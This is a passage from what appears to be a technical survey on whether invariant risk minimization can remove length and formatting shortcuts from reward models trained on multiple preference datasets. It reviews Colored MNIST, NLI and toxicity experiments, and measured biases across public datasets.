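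A dialogue in the appendix of *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* proposes a similar diagnostic for features nobody has named. If models trained separately on each environment disagree a lot, they are probably exploiting spurious correlations, provided the environments overlap in their invariant features. Sources with entirely different kinds of prompts might not overlap enough for disagreement to be good evidence of spurious correlations.

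### Comparing the penalty with shuffled source labels

A developer can also test the penalty itself. They train an ordinary pooled model and compute its IRMv1 penalty on held-out pairs, using each pair's true source. They then shuffle the source labels, keeping each source the same size, and recompute the penalty, perhaps 1,000 times. The shuffled sources differ only by chance. Shuffling sources of equal size does not change the average gradient over all pairs, so if the penalty is higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones, the excess comes from real differences between sources.

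For rates of 60%, 62% and 64%, with length as the only feature and the model's average prediction matching the sample, the comparison looks like this:

| Pairs per source | Typical penalty, true sources | Exceeded by 5% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00011 |
| 10,000 | 0.000068 | 0.000011 |

With 1,000 pairs per source, the true penalty would often fall within the range of the shuffled ones, but with 10,000 it would fall clearly outside it. The developer should also repeat the calculation at the batch size planned for training, since a difference that is obvious in the full dataset can disappear in batches of 64.

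This comparison covers everything that affects the model's scores, including shortcuts that nobody has named. But a large penalty does not identify its cause, which could be a difference in annotators' error rates. A small penalty can also hide differences that cancel. In the earlier two-source example with length and formatting, the pooled model had zero penalty even though each shortcut's best weight differed by a factor of two between the sources. The regression would detect those differences and the shuffling test would not, so a developer should run both. If the regression finds differences but the true penalty is similar to the shuffled ones, the sources vary, but IRMv1 has almost no signal to move the model away from pooled training.

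## What happened in experiments with two to four environments?

The belief that two environments are often enough comes mainly from Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues took a standard collection of handwritten digits and gave 0–4 one label and 5–9 another. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape agreed with its final label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

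A model trained on pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, because it classified the digits mainly by colour. A model trained with IRMv1 reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. A model given only grey images scored 73.0% on the test, and the highest possible expected accuracy for a model that ignores colour was 75%.

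### What the designers built into the digits

Colored MNIST has exactly one shortcut, and for one shortcut the linear theorem requires two environments. The success is therefore no evidence that two would be enough for five shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues also kept the agreement between shape and label the same in both environments and drew the digits from the same collection, so apart from sampling error, the environments differed only in how reliably colour predicted the label. They deliberately added label noise to make colour a better predictor than shape, which guaranteed that pooled training would fail once the colours were reversed.

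Preference datasets have none of these guarantees, since their prompts, response generators and annotators all differ at once.

A less familiar experiment in the same paper had more shortcuts than environments. It was a regression problem with ten causal features, ten non-causal features and three environments for training. Theorem 9 would require 13 environments for a predictor that keeps ten of the 20 features, but IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training and ICP in all eight versions of the problem. The environments differed widely, however. The standard deviation of the noise, either in the outcome or in the non-causal features, was 0.2, 2 and 5 in the three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that two environments suffice in problems where only the causal features can give matching predictions in both, but they leave open which problems those are.

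### Changing the gap and the number of environments

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied the settings of Colored MNIST one at a time. They first kept colour's average agreement with the label at 80% and widened the gap in agreement between the two training environments. IRMv1 outperformed pooled training at any gap, but it did better than guessing only once the gap reached about five percentage points. As the gap grew further, its test accuracy rose steadily towards the 70.6% achieved by a model trained on grey images.

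A five-point gap would be less useful in preference data, because length is usually a much weaker shortcut than colour was with these digits. By the calculation in the previous section, the penalty for sources where longer responses win 60%, 62% and 64% of the time is only about a tenth of the penalty for the digits at a five-point gap.

Choe and colleagues also varied the number of environments, while keeping the highest colour reliability at 90% and the lowest at 70%. The variances in the table follow from the rates they chose.

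| Environments | Colour–label agreement | Variance of the rates | IRMv1 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70%, 90% | 0.0100 | 70.1% |
| 3 | 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.0067 | 69.6% |
| 5 | evenly spaced, 70% to 90% | 0.0050 | 68.3% |
| 5 | unevenly spaced, 70% to 90% | 0.0051 | 68.5% |
| 10 | evenly spaced, 70% to 90% | 0.0041 | 68.4% |

Pooled training on the two-environment version scored 28.5%. Adding environments did not improve IRMv1's accuracy and may have lowered it slightly, though the differences are within the variation between runs. Choe and colleagues suggest that the average gap between environments matters, and this gap shrinks as more environments share the same range. The number of images in each environment also fell, from 25,000 to 5,000. There was only one shortcut, so a third environment had nothing left to rule out. The experiment therefore supports collecting sources that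 are far apart, but it cannot show how many sources would be needed to rule out several shortcuts.

Two further variations are closer to preference data. In one, shape predicted the label better than colour did. Colour agreed with the label only 55% of the time in one environment and 65% in the other, which is a plausible range for length. Pooled training scored 61.6% on the reversed test, while IRMv1 scored 71.6%, the same as the grey-image model. Each environment had 25,000 images, about 13 times the number at which sampling noise equals the signal. This is more hopeful than the 30 to 50 times estimated from the sample-size experiment in the previous section. At this multiple, the sources at 60%, 62% and 64% would need roughly 38,000 pairs each.

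In the other variation, Choe and colleagues kept colour's agreement with the label at 80% and 90%, but let the rate of label noise differ between the environments, so that shape was also more reliable in one than in the other. At a difference of five points, IRMv1 still scored 70.4%. When shape varied by ten points, as much as colour did, its accuracy fell to about 50%. Beyond that, it increasingly favoured colour and ended up near the accuracy of pooled training. IRMv1 thus kept whichever feature varied less. If annotators' response to quality varies more between preference datasets than their response to length does, the IRMv1 penalty would push a reward model towards length.

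IRMv1 also lost its advantage when the labels had no noise. With colour again matching the label 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments, pooled training scored 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%, even after 20 times as many training steps, while the grey-image model scored 97.9%. Preference labels are noisy enough that this case is unlikely to arise.

### From digits to sentences

Choe and colleagues repeated the design with text. They took about 67,000 sentences from a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, flipped a quarter of the labels, and ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The punctuation agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. A small network that read only the average of each sentence's word vectors scored 30.4% after pooled training and 61.4% with IRMv1. The same network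 scored 61.5% without the added punctuation.

This is about the best result IRMv1 could have achieved, but the researchers chose the training settings, including $\lambda$, partly by accuracy on the reversed test data. A developer who does not know how the shortcut will change has no such data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) repeated the task with two environments and again found IRMv1 close to the optimum with 25% label noise. Without the noise, IRMv1 fell well short of the paper's own method.

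The gains were much smaller with a pretrained language model. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They always used two training environments, and moved gradually from an artificial problem to real biases. The table gives the results on test examples where the bias points to the wrong answer.

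| Data and bias | Bias agrees with label in training | Pooled | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial strings, artificial bias | 80%, 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Real sentences, an inserted marker for each label | 70%, 90% | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences, telltale wording in the second sentence | 70%, 90% | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real sentences, word overlap between the two | 70%, 90% | 62.7 (F1) | 64.1 (F1) |

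The last three rows used BERT, a language model with far more capacity than the earlier networks. In the second row, BERT trained on the original sentences scored 88.9%, so IRMv1 closed less than half of the gap. Dranker and colleagues note that pooled training already used the sentences' content there, because content predicted the label better than the inserted marker did. IRMv1 therefore had less to correct, but it still did not remove the marker's influence. On the word-overlap bias, its average gain of 1.4 points was smaller than the variation between its runs. It also lost six points on examples where the telltale wording suggested the right answer.

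They then separately varied how many examples contained the bias, how strongly it predicted the label, and how many examples there were. IRMv1 did best relative to pooled training when all three were high. With less data, pooled training did better on both real biases, and on word overlap IRMv1 did better only at the largest size, about 245,000 examples. Some runs on the smaller datasets, which still had roughly 90,000 to 150,000 examples, fell to near-chance accuracy on both training and validation data, so a developer would notice this failure without a special test set.

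To build environments that differed in a real bias, Dranker and colleagues first had to train a separate model on only the biased feature. They used its predictions to sort examples by whether the bias favored the right answer, then sampled examples to give each environment the bias strength they wanted. They therefore knew the bias in advance and chose the 20-point gap themselves. On two outside benchmarks with somewhat different biases, IRMv1 matched pooled training on one and did worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues concluded that IRM might reduce the biases its environments target but does not extend to other kinds.

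### A shortcut that both environments shared

Adragna, Creager and colleagues found the same limitation in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, in a form closer to the problem with preference datasets. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on news articles. Toxic comments in their data mention certain groups more often, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The researchers tested whether IRM would prevent this.

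The experiments, one for each of four identities, used about 450,000 comments that annotators had marked for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. In every environment, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the identity. Whether a comment mentioned the identity matched whether it was labeled toxic 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Both classifiers were logistic regressions on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model produces to summarize each comment. The right-hand columns below come from a second run, in which the classifiers also received a yes-or-no input for whether the comment mentioned the identity.

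| Identity | Pooled | IRMv1 | Pooled, identity given | IRMv1, identity given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 40.2% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.8% |

IRMv1 did better than pooled training on three of the four identities, but scored roughly 3 to 6 points lower on data like the training data. It also made the error rates more equal between comments that mentioned the identity and those that did not. Giving the classifiers the identity as an input hurt pooled training far more than it hurt IRMv1, which suggests that IRMv1 relied less on identity. But IRMv1's accuracy remained well below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a classifier that ignored identity completely. As in the film-review task, they had chosen the training settings partly by accuracy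 on the test environment.

They then suspected that IRMv1 was using the length of the comment instead. To check, they replaced the sentence embeddings with simpler ones made from word vectors. One version added up the vectors of all the words in a comment, so longer comments tended to have larger embeddings. The other averaged them, which keeps the direction of the embedding but hides the comment's length. With sums, IRMv1 scored 62.3% on the test environment and pooled training scored 56.5%. With averages, pooled training fell to 12.0%, about what a classifier would score using only identity. IRMv1 fell to exactly 50% on both the training distribution and the test environment, so it had found no feature it could use.

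Adragna and colleagues conclude that comment length was the invariant feature behind IRMv1's advantage. They made the two environments differ only in how identity related to toxicity, so length could keep the same relation to toxicity in both and pass the invariance test, even though length does not make a comment toxic. They warn that the classifier would probably do worse on Twitter, which limits comment length.

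But the evidence for length is indirect. Averaging also makes the embeddings much smaller relative to the explicit identity input, which these runs included. Both classifiers penalized large weights, and a small input needs a large weight to have any influence. That could explain why even pooled training seemed to ignore the words, although Choe and colleagues could classify film reviews using averaged word vectors. Too heavy a penalty can also cause a collapse to 50%. Rescaling the averages, or adding length back as a single input, would separate these explanations.

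Even so, this is the closest precedent for preference datasets that share a length bias. Suppose three datasets differ in how much their annotators like lists, while longer responses win 62% of the time in all of them. The penalty would discourage reliance on lists but not on length. A moderate penalty could even increase reliance on length, as it raised the weight on correctness, the stable feature, in the previous section's example.

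The developer might not notice that a reward model relies on length. In the toxicity experiment, length remained a useful predictor in the test environment, so relying on it improved the score. A reward model that relied on length would likewise score better on another dataset with the usual length bias. The harm would appear only when the developer trained a language model against the reward model and the responses grew longer.

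### Reward models

No published experiment seems to train a reward model with an IRM-type penalty across several preference datasets, so no ablation shows how the result changes between, say, two sources and four. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 differs in what it treats as an environment, what it holds constant, or what kind of model it trains.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) has the closest title to this topic. Its method, DIAL, uses one source dataset with preference labels and one target dataset without them, for example Reddit answers in English and machine translations into Korean. A reward head learns preferences from the source, while a second head, the critic, estimates the distance between the language model's embeddings of the two datasets. The language model is trained to reduce that distance. A distance of zero would mean that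 the critic cannot distinguish source from target.

DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to three other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring them from cleaned-up text to ordinary internet posts. With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The gain was less clear when the model learned from short arguments and then scored full essays. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.556, compared with 0.508 for a model trained only on the short arguments, 0.562 for a simpler baseline, and 0.855 for a model trained on labelled essays.

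DIAL makes the features have the same distribution in both datasets, while IRM requires the same features to predict the same label. These requirements can conflict. If longer answers win in the English data, their translations will usually be longer too, so the embeddings can match perfectly with the length bias intact. With labels from only one source, the method cannot detect whether length predicts preference differently elsewhere. Matching distributions would also favor features that hide real differences in quality between datasets, the same problem as with ISR-Cov and IFM. Wu and Choudhury's results are therefore good evidence that DIAL can transfer preferences to a new language or style, but provide little evidence about whether it removes a shortcut.

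Another approach compares different wordings of the same request. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, train the language model itself to respond to a harmful request the same way whether it appears as a multiple-choice question or in a misleading story. A common invariance penalty is the variance of the loss across environments, but a model can reduce that variance by getting worse at the multiple-choice version, where the feedback is reliable. Their method fixes the reliable version as an anchor and moves only the others towards it. They report gains of 12.71% in accuracy across groups of related prompts and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones. A reward model would have the same problem if a developer penalized differences in loss between a carefully labelled dataset and a noisy one, though IRMv1 does not require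 equal losses.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does combine preference pairs with an invariance penalty. Its model recommends products and learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. An algorithm finds the environments by clustering the data, so the researchers do not set their number. The penalty again matches distributions, this time of the model's outputs. The researchers report an average improvement of 17.17% across four kinds of change in the data, but because the clusters are inferred, the result does not show how many distinct sources the method needs.

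*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) also applies an IRM-style penalty to reward functions, but it infers the reward from the behaviour of several experts instead of from pairs of responses. The method improved how well the learned behaviour transferred to new conditions. But the right penalty weight depended strongly on the data, and the paper identifies the lack of an automatic way to set it as the method's main limitation.

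Most work on removing length bias from reward models does not compare data sources. In its length experiments, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* compares its method with reward models designed to reduce length bias and with a fixed deduction per unit of length, but not with an invariance penalty across datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) corrects the reward for several shortcuts at once, using a measure of similarity between responses that reflects those shortcuts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how each training pair in Skywork v0.2 affects the model's results on a benchmark, then reweights the pairs and retrains. Unlike an invariance penalty, these methods can target a length bias that is identical in every dataset, but the developer has to supply a description of the shortcut or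 a benchmark that exposes it.

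## Do the available preference datasets differ enough?

Without a direct test of an invariance penalty on several preference datasets, the biases measured in those datasets are the best guide to whether it could work. The rate at which longer responses win varies by several percentage points between sources, a difference that tens of thousands of pairs could probably detect. The preference for lists seems to vary much less, at least across the three training collections measured in the same way. Some of the largest datasets also contain pairs from one another.

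### The main public datasets

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describe the size and origin of most of the datasets in the table. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) covers PRISM and Community Alignment, and *HelpSteer* (2023) describes its own annotators. The longer-wins rates come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), except the one for HH-RLHF, which comes from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The counts of lists in winning and losing responses come from *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). A dash means these sources lack the information.

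| Dataset | Size | Responses written by | Labelled by | Longer-wins rate | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Over 160,000 pairs | Language models of one family | People | 58% | — |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts, four responses each | 17 language models | GPT-4 | — | In 34.5% of winners, 27.9% of losers |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 rated responses | Language models | About 200 people | — | — |
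| HelpSteer2 | About 10,700 prompts, two responses each | Language models | Over 1,000 people | — | — |
| Chatbot Arena (55K release) | 49,865 pairs | Over 70 language models | Users | — | In 38.8% of winners, 31.7% of losers |
| PRISM | 57,900 pairs | 21 language models | About 1,400 users | — | — |
| Community Alignment (English subset) | 137,000 pairs | One language model | About 770 users | — | — |
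| Skywork v0.2 | Merged collection | Mixed | Mixed | — | Structured response wins 65.5% when only one is structured |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs, merged | Many language models | — | — | — |
| RLHFlow | 700,000 to 800,000 pairs, merged | Mixed | Mixed | — | In 15.0% of winners, 10.8% of losers |
| WebGPT | 19,600 pairs | A language model | People | 55.7% | — |
| Stack | 100,000 pairs used | People | Upvotes | 59.6% | — |
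| RLCD | 40,000 pairs | A language model | The prompts used to generate each pair | 63.1% | — |

The Skywork figure is not comparable with the other list figures because it counts only pairs in which one response is structured and the other is not. The HH-RLHF rate comes from the test set of one version of the data, and it may count responses of equal length differently from the three rates below it.

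### Longer responses usually win

The three datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured were made in very different ways. In WebGPT, people compared a language model's answers to general questions. Stack contains human-written answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote one response after a prompt for a helpful answer and another after a prompt for an unhelpful one, and nobody judged the responses. The longer response still won more than half the time in all three datasets, and the rates span only 7.4 percentage points.

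Length bias can also vary within a dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that in its human-labelled data, winning responses were 3.6% longer than losing ones in the multilingual subset and 19.4% longer in the coding subset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) puts the average length difference in HH-RLHF at only 2.87 words.

A small bias in the data can still produce a large one in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their datasets and measured the correlation between length and its scores for eight responses to the same prompt. WebGPT had the smallest share of pairs in which the longer response won, but its reward model had the highest correlation, 0.72, compared with 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The model was most confident about pairs in which the longer response won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which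 the shorter one won. It seems to have learned length from a small set of easy pairs and little from the rest.

They then trained language models against these reward models. When they compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. A reward based on length alone worked about as well as the learned reward. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the model trained on length to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges may also have had a length bias.

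Removing the imbalance did not always remove the bias. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD, and accuracy fell on all three. If every source were balanced this way, longer responses would win 50% of the time in each, so comparing those rates would not reveal a length bias like the one that remained on RLCD.

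Length may also count as more than one shortcut. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that reward models' scores rose steadily with length for short responses, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. If the final layer can score short and long responses differently, invariant learning has to rule out more than one length dimension.

### Lists, jargon and other surface features

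Zhang and colleagues counted seven patterns in three training datasets and in AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares models' answers with reference answers. In all four, lists were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, by 4.2 percentage points in RLHFlow, 6.6 in UltraFeedback, 7.2 in Chatbot Arena and 11.8 in AlpacaEval. Preferred answers were also longer, by 13% to 20% in the training datasets and 36% in AlpacaEval. Exclamation marks were more common in preferred answers in Chatbot Arena but less common in UltraFeedback and RLHFlow.

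Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a wider set of features in Skywork v0.2. Besides the 65.5% rate for structured responses, they found that when only one response used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork. To make each test pair, they had a language model exaggerate one feature of a response, then rewrite the result without the exaggeration, so that the model had rewritten both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

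The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. The five features correlated positively with a strong reward model's choices but negatively with people's, so Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. Jargon was one of the features on which the models' choices differed most from people's, yet the response with more jargon won only about 54% of the time in the training data. If the rate is similar in other datasets, an invariance penalty would leave the models' preference for jargon in place.

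Their own remedy is to add counterexamples, which they make by taking training pairs in which neither response shows the bias and having GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to show it strongly. The original winner remains the winner, so the reward model trains on many pairs in which, for example, jargon loses. They add some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from changing too much, then fine-tune the reward model on the combined data.

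The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement was in vagueness (where disagreement fell by 22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not overvalued those features and the new pairs overcorrected them. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Like other methods aimed at particular shortcuts, this one requires someone to identify the bias first.

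### Shortcuts that exist in only one dataset

PRISM and Community Alignment are useful to compare because both record conversations in which users rate responses to their own prompts. They differ mainly in which models write the responses. In PRISM, up to four of 21 language models respond to the first prompt in a conversation, and the model the user prefers writes all later responses, whereas in Community Alignment a single Llama model writes every response.

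Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They compared the probability the model gave to the correct winner with and without the pair in its training data. A large difference means the model memorized the pair. They then looked for features of the responses, users and models that predicted this difference.

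In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward model learned to recognize the style of popular models, and it memorized the pairs in which a less popular one won. In Community Alignment, an important predictor was whether the user had at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users and the others in their English or topics, but almost all of the less educated users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned something about how the dataset was collected.

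Length was a shortcut in both PRISM and Community Alignment. The reward models favoured the longer and more complex response in unseen pairs and memorized the exceptions. They also favoured responses that complied with the request, but the evidence for this comes mostly from PRISM, because responses in Community Alignment rarely differed in compliance. These results are associations from models with one billion parameters, although a smaller test with three billion gave similar results.

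An invariance penalty may not remove a reward model's preference for popular models, even though this shortcut predicts the label in only one dataset. If the response from the more popular model wins 65% of the time in PRISM, a reward model that gives it 0.62 extra points is correctly calibrated there. In Community Alignment, both responses come from the same model, so the extra points cancel and affect neither the loss nor the penalty. The penalty on the shortcut is therefore zero in both datasets. To expose the shortcut, another source would have to include responses from several models and show a different preference between them.

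In practice, the situation is slightly better, because a reward model's input includes the style of a response but not the name of the model that wrote it. If Community Alignment's responses also vary in the style typical of a popular model in PRISM, and its users like that style less than PRISM's users do, the penalty can detect the difference.

### How many separate sources are there?

Several of the datasets overlap. TuluDPO includes UltraFeedback, and Skywork v0.2 includes HelpSteer2. RLHFlow includes HH-RLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and five other datasets. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, UltraFeedback supplies about 340,000 of RLHFlow's 796,000 pairs, or 43%.

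A merged dataset can still be useful alongside one of its parts. If 43% of RLHFlow comes from UltraFeedback, the difference in bias between the two is 57% of the difference between UltraFeedback and the rest of RLHFlow. The penalty depends on the square of that difference, so keeping the shared pairs reduces the signal to about a third of what the developer would get by removing them. The merged dataset is fully redundant only if the developer already uses all its parts separately.

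Datasets with no pairs in common can still share prompts, response generators or judges. RLCD takes its prompts from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback and Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of correct and faulty code, both draw on a collection called Evol-Instruct. GPT-4 wrote some of UltraFeedback's responses and judged all of them. It also judged two smaller datasets in RLHFlow, so in total about 45% of RLHFlow's pairs have GPT-4 labels.

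Datasets labeled by the same judge are more likely to share a bias. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of responses that were identical except for one pattern, it preferred the version with the pattern 76% to 90% of the time. The judge's instructions seem to matter as well. GPT-4 judged both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, but winners were far more likely than losers to contain bold type in AlpacaEval and only slightly more likely in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less biased because GPT-4 first graded specific qualities such as truthfulness. The difference could also come from the responses, since AlpacaEval compares a different set of models.

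Djuhera and colleagues also found that the reward model FsfairX agreed with a similar share of the labels, 70–80%, in each of TuluDPO, ORPO (another merged collection), UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. But FsfairX was trained on RLHFlow, which includes UltraFeedback, so its agreement rates are not independent evidence of how similar these datasets are.

One way to estimate the effective number of environments is to list each source's bias on every measured shortcut, then find the principal components of the differences between sources. With $v_i$ for the variance along component $i$,

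$$N_{\text{eff}} = 1+\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

Three sources score 3 if they differ equally in two directions, and 2 if their biases lie on a line. The score depends only on the directions of the differences, not their size, so sources that differ only slightly can still score well.

For RLHFlow, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, the six patterns other than length give an effective number of about 2.2. This calculation scales each pattern by its variability and assumes that a pattern in one response does not make it more likely in the other. RLHFlow and UltraFeedback are close together, and Chatbot Arena differs from both mainly in bold type and exclamation marks. Adding AlpacaEval as a fourth source lowers the number to 2.1, because AlpacaEval differs from the others almost entirely in bold type.

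Human-labelled datasets without shared pairs may differ more. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly annotators favoured various traits in Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. A positive score means they favoured the trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
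| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

On these four traits, the effective number of sources is 2.9, so each of the three datasets adds almost a full source. However, these traits are among those that differed most between the datasets. *Feedback Forensics* describes most traits as similar in strength across the three.

No one seems to have measured UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, HelpSteer2 and Skywork v0.2 the same way. Two of them contain another dataset on the list, so a developer who uses all four probably has closer to three effective sources than four.

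### The penalty at the measured rates

For each feature, the formula from the one-shortcut example, $w^2V$, gives the penalty the pooled model would have if it used only that feature. The table also shows the number of pairs per source at which the signal equals the sampling noise.

| Feature | Sources | Win rates | Mean penalty | Pairs per source for signal to equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
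| Length | WebGPT, Stack, RLCD | 55.7%, 59.6%, 63.1% | 0.00013 | 260 |
| Verbosity | MultiPref, Chatbot Arena, PRISM | 67%, 58%, 63% | 0.00036 | 170 |
| Bold type | RLHFlow, Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback | 58%, 63%, 55% | 0.0000013 | 2,100 |
| Lists | RLHFlow, Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback | 59%, 58%, 58% | 0.0000004 | 21,000 |

Only the rates in the top row are direct measurements. The verbosity rates come from reading each score as the share of pairs in which the winner was more verbose minus the share in which the loser was. The rates for bold type and lists again assume that the pattern appears independently in the two responses. Prompts that call for a list probably produce one in both responses, so the true rates are likely higher and could differ more.

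Length gives a usable signal if the datasets are large enough. If the model can also score correctness, and the correct response wins 65% of the time, the signal from WebGPT, Stack and RLCD equals the noise at about 1,200 pairs per source. Based on the coloured-digit experiments, IRM might need 13 to more than 50 times as many pairs to succeed, or roughly 16,000 to 65,000 per source. WebGPT has 19,600, which is near the bottom of that range. On the same assumptions, MultiPref, Chatbot Arena and PRISM would each need about 7,000 to 29,000 pairs, and Chatbot Arena and PRISM both have more. In batches of 64, though, the noise would be 8 to 19 times the signal in either set of sources.

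Adding a fourth source might not strengthen the signal. If HH-RLHF's 58% were comparable with the three rates from Singhal and colleagues, including it would lower the variance by about a fifth, because 58% lies within their range.

The signal for lists almost vanishes, partly because the rates are so similar and partly because exactly one response has a list in only 23% to 46% of pairs. If a share $f$ of pairs differ in a feature, the gradient is multiplied by $f$ and the penalty by $f^2$. Halving the weight on lists would take a $\lambda$ of roughly 14,000, compared with 175 for length in WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. A $\lambda$ that large would also suppress quality if quality's win rate varied at all between sources.

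Rarity weakens the penalty for bold type even more, because only 4% to 11% of pairs have it in exactly one response. Bold type can still strongly affect a reward model. In RLHFlow, it appears in 2.4% of winners and 1.7% of losers, yet FsfairX, which was trained on that data, scored the bold version of otherwise identical responses higher 95.5% of the time. By contrast, exclamation marks help in one source and hurt in the other two, so their effects nearly cancel in the merged data and pooled training already gives them almost no weight.

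The penalty has to rule out combinations of shortcuts as well as single ones. By the linear theorem, the three collections in the bottom rows leave four of the six pattern dimensions unconstrained, or five of seven with length included. The most predictive mixture of patterns with the same bias in all three collections is mostly lists, and it retains 92% of the six patterns' combined predictive strength in RLHFlow, 79% in UltraFeedback and 59% in Chatbot Arena. So an exact invariance constraint would leave much of the formatting bias in place, even with unlimited data.

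MultiPref, Chatbot Arena and PRISM leave two dimensions of their four traits unconstrained. If the traits are independent and have equal variance, the best remaining mixture of them retains only 20% to 39% of their combined strength, so these datasets look like better sources for an invariance penalty. But the result covers only traits that vary a lot, and a trait with the same bias in all three datasets would remain at full strength.

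Four independent sources would leave two of Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features unconstrained, and three effective sources would leave three. The number of shortcuts is probably not much larger than five. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets, and Movva and colleagues found that a small number of features explain most of it in seven. Some of those features are good qualities rather than shortcuts. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that one small set of preferences generalizes across datasets and topics. Having so few preferences keeps the number of sources needed fairly low, but their generality also suggests that different datasets reward many of the same things.

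Quality may vary between sources as much as length does. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped a growing share of the labels in four datasets and trained a reward model on each version. The models' predictions moved towards even odds faster on HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than on the other two. They take this as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. They also found that HH-RLHF's response pairs are more alike than UltraFeedback's, which probably makes the better response harder to identify. If the better response won 61%, 65% and 69% of the time in three sources, quality would vary slightly more than length does in WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Choe and colleagues' experiment suggests that the penalty would then favour length.

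The datasets also cover different subjects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which users made claims. Most of the claims in HH-RLHF were about facts, while Community Alignment had relatively more about morals, relationships and the users themselves. Annotators may still treat length and lists the same way across datasets that differ in subject.

### When the longer answer is better

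People may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that annotators expect longer answers to contain more relevant information, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate when it makes an answer more informative. Longer answers could therefore win at similar rates across datasets because people everywhere value detail. In that case, a reward model that kept some preference for length would be correct.

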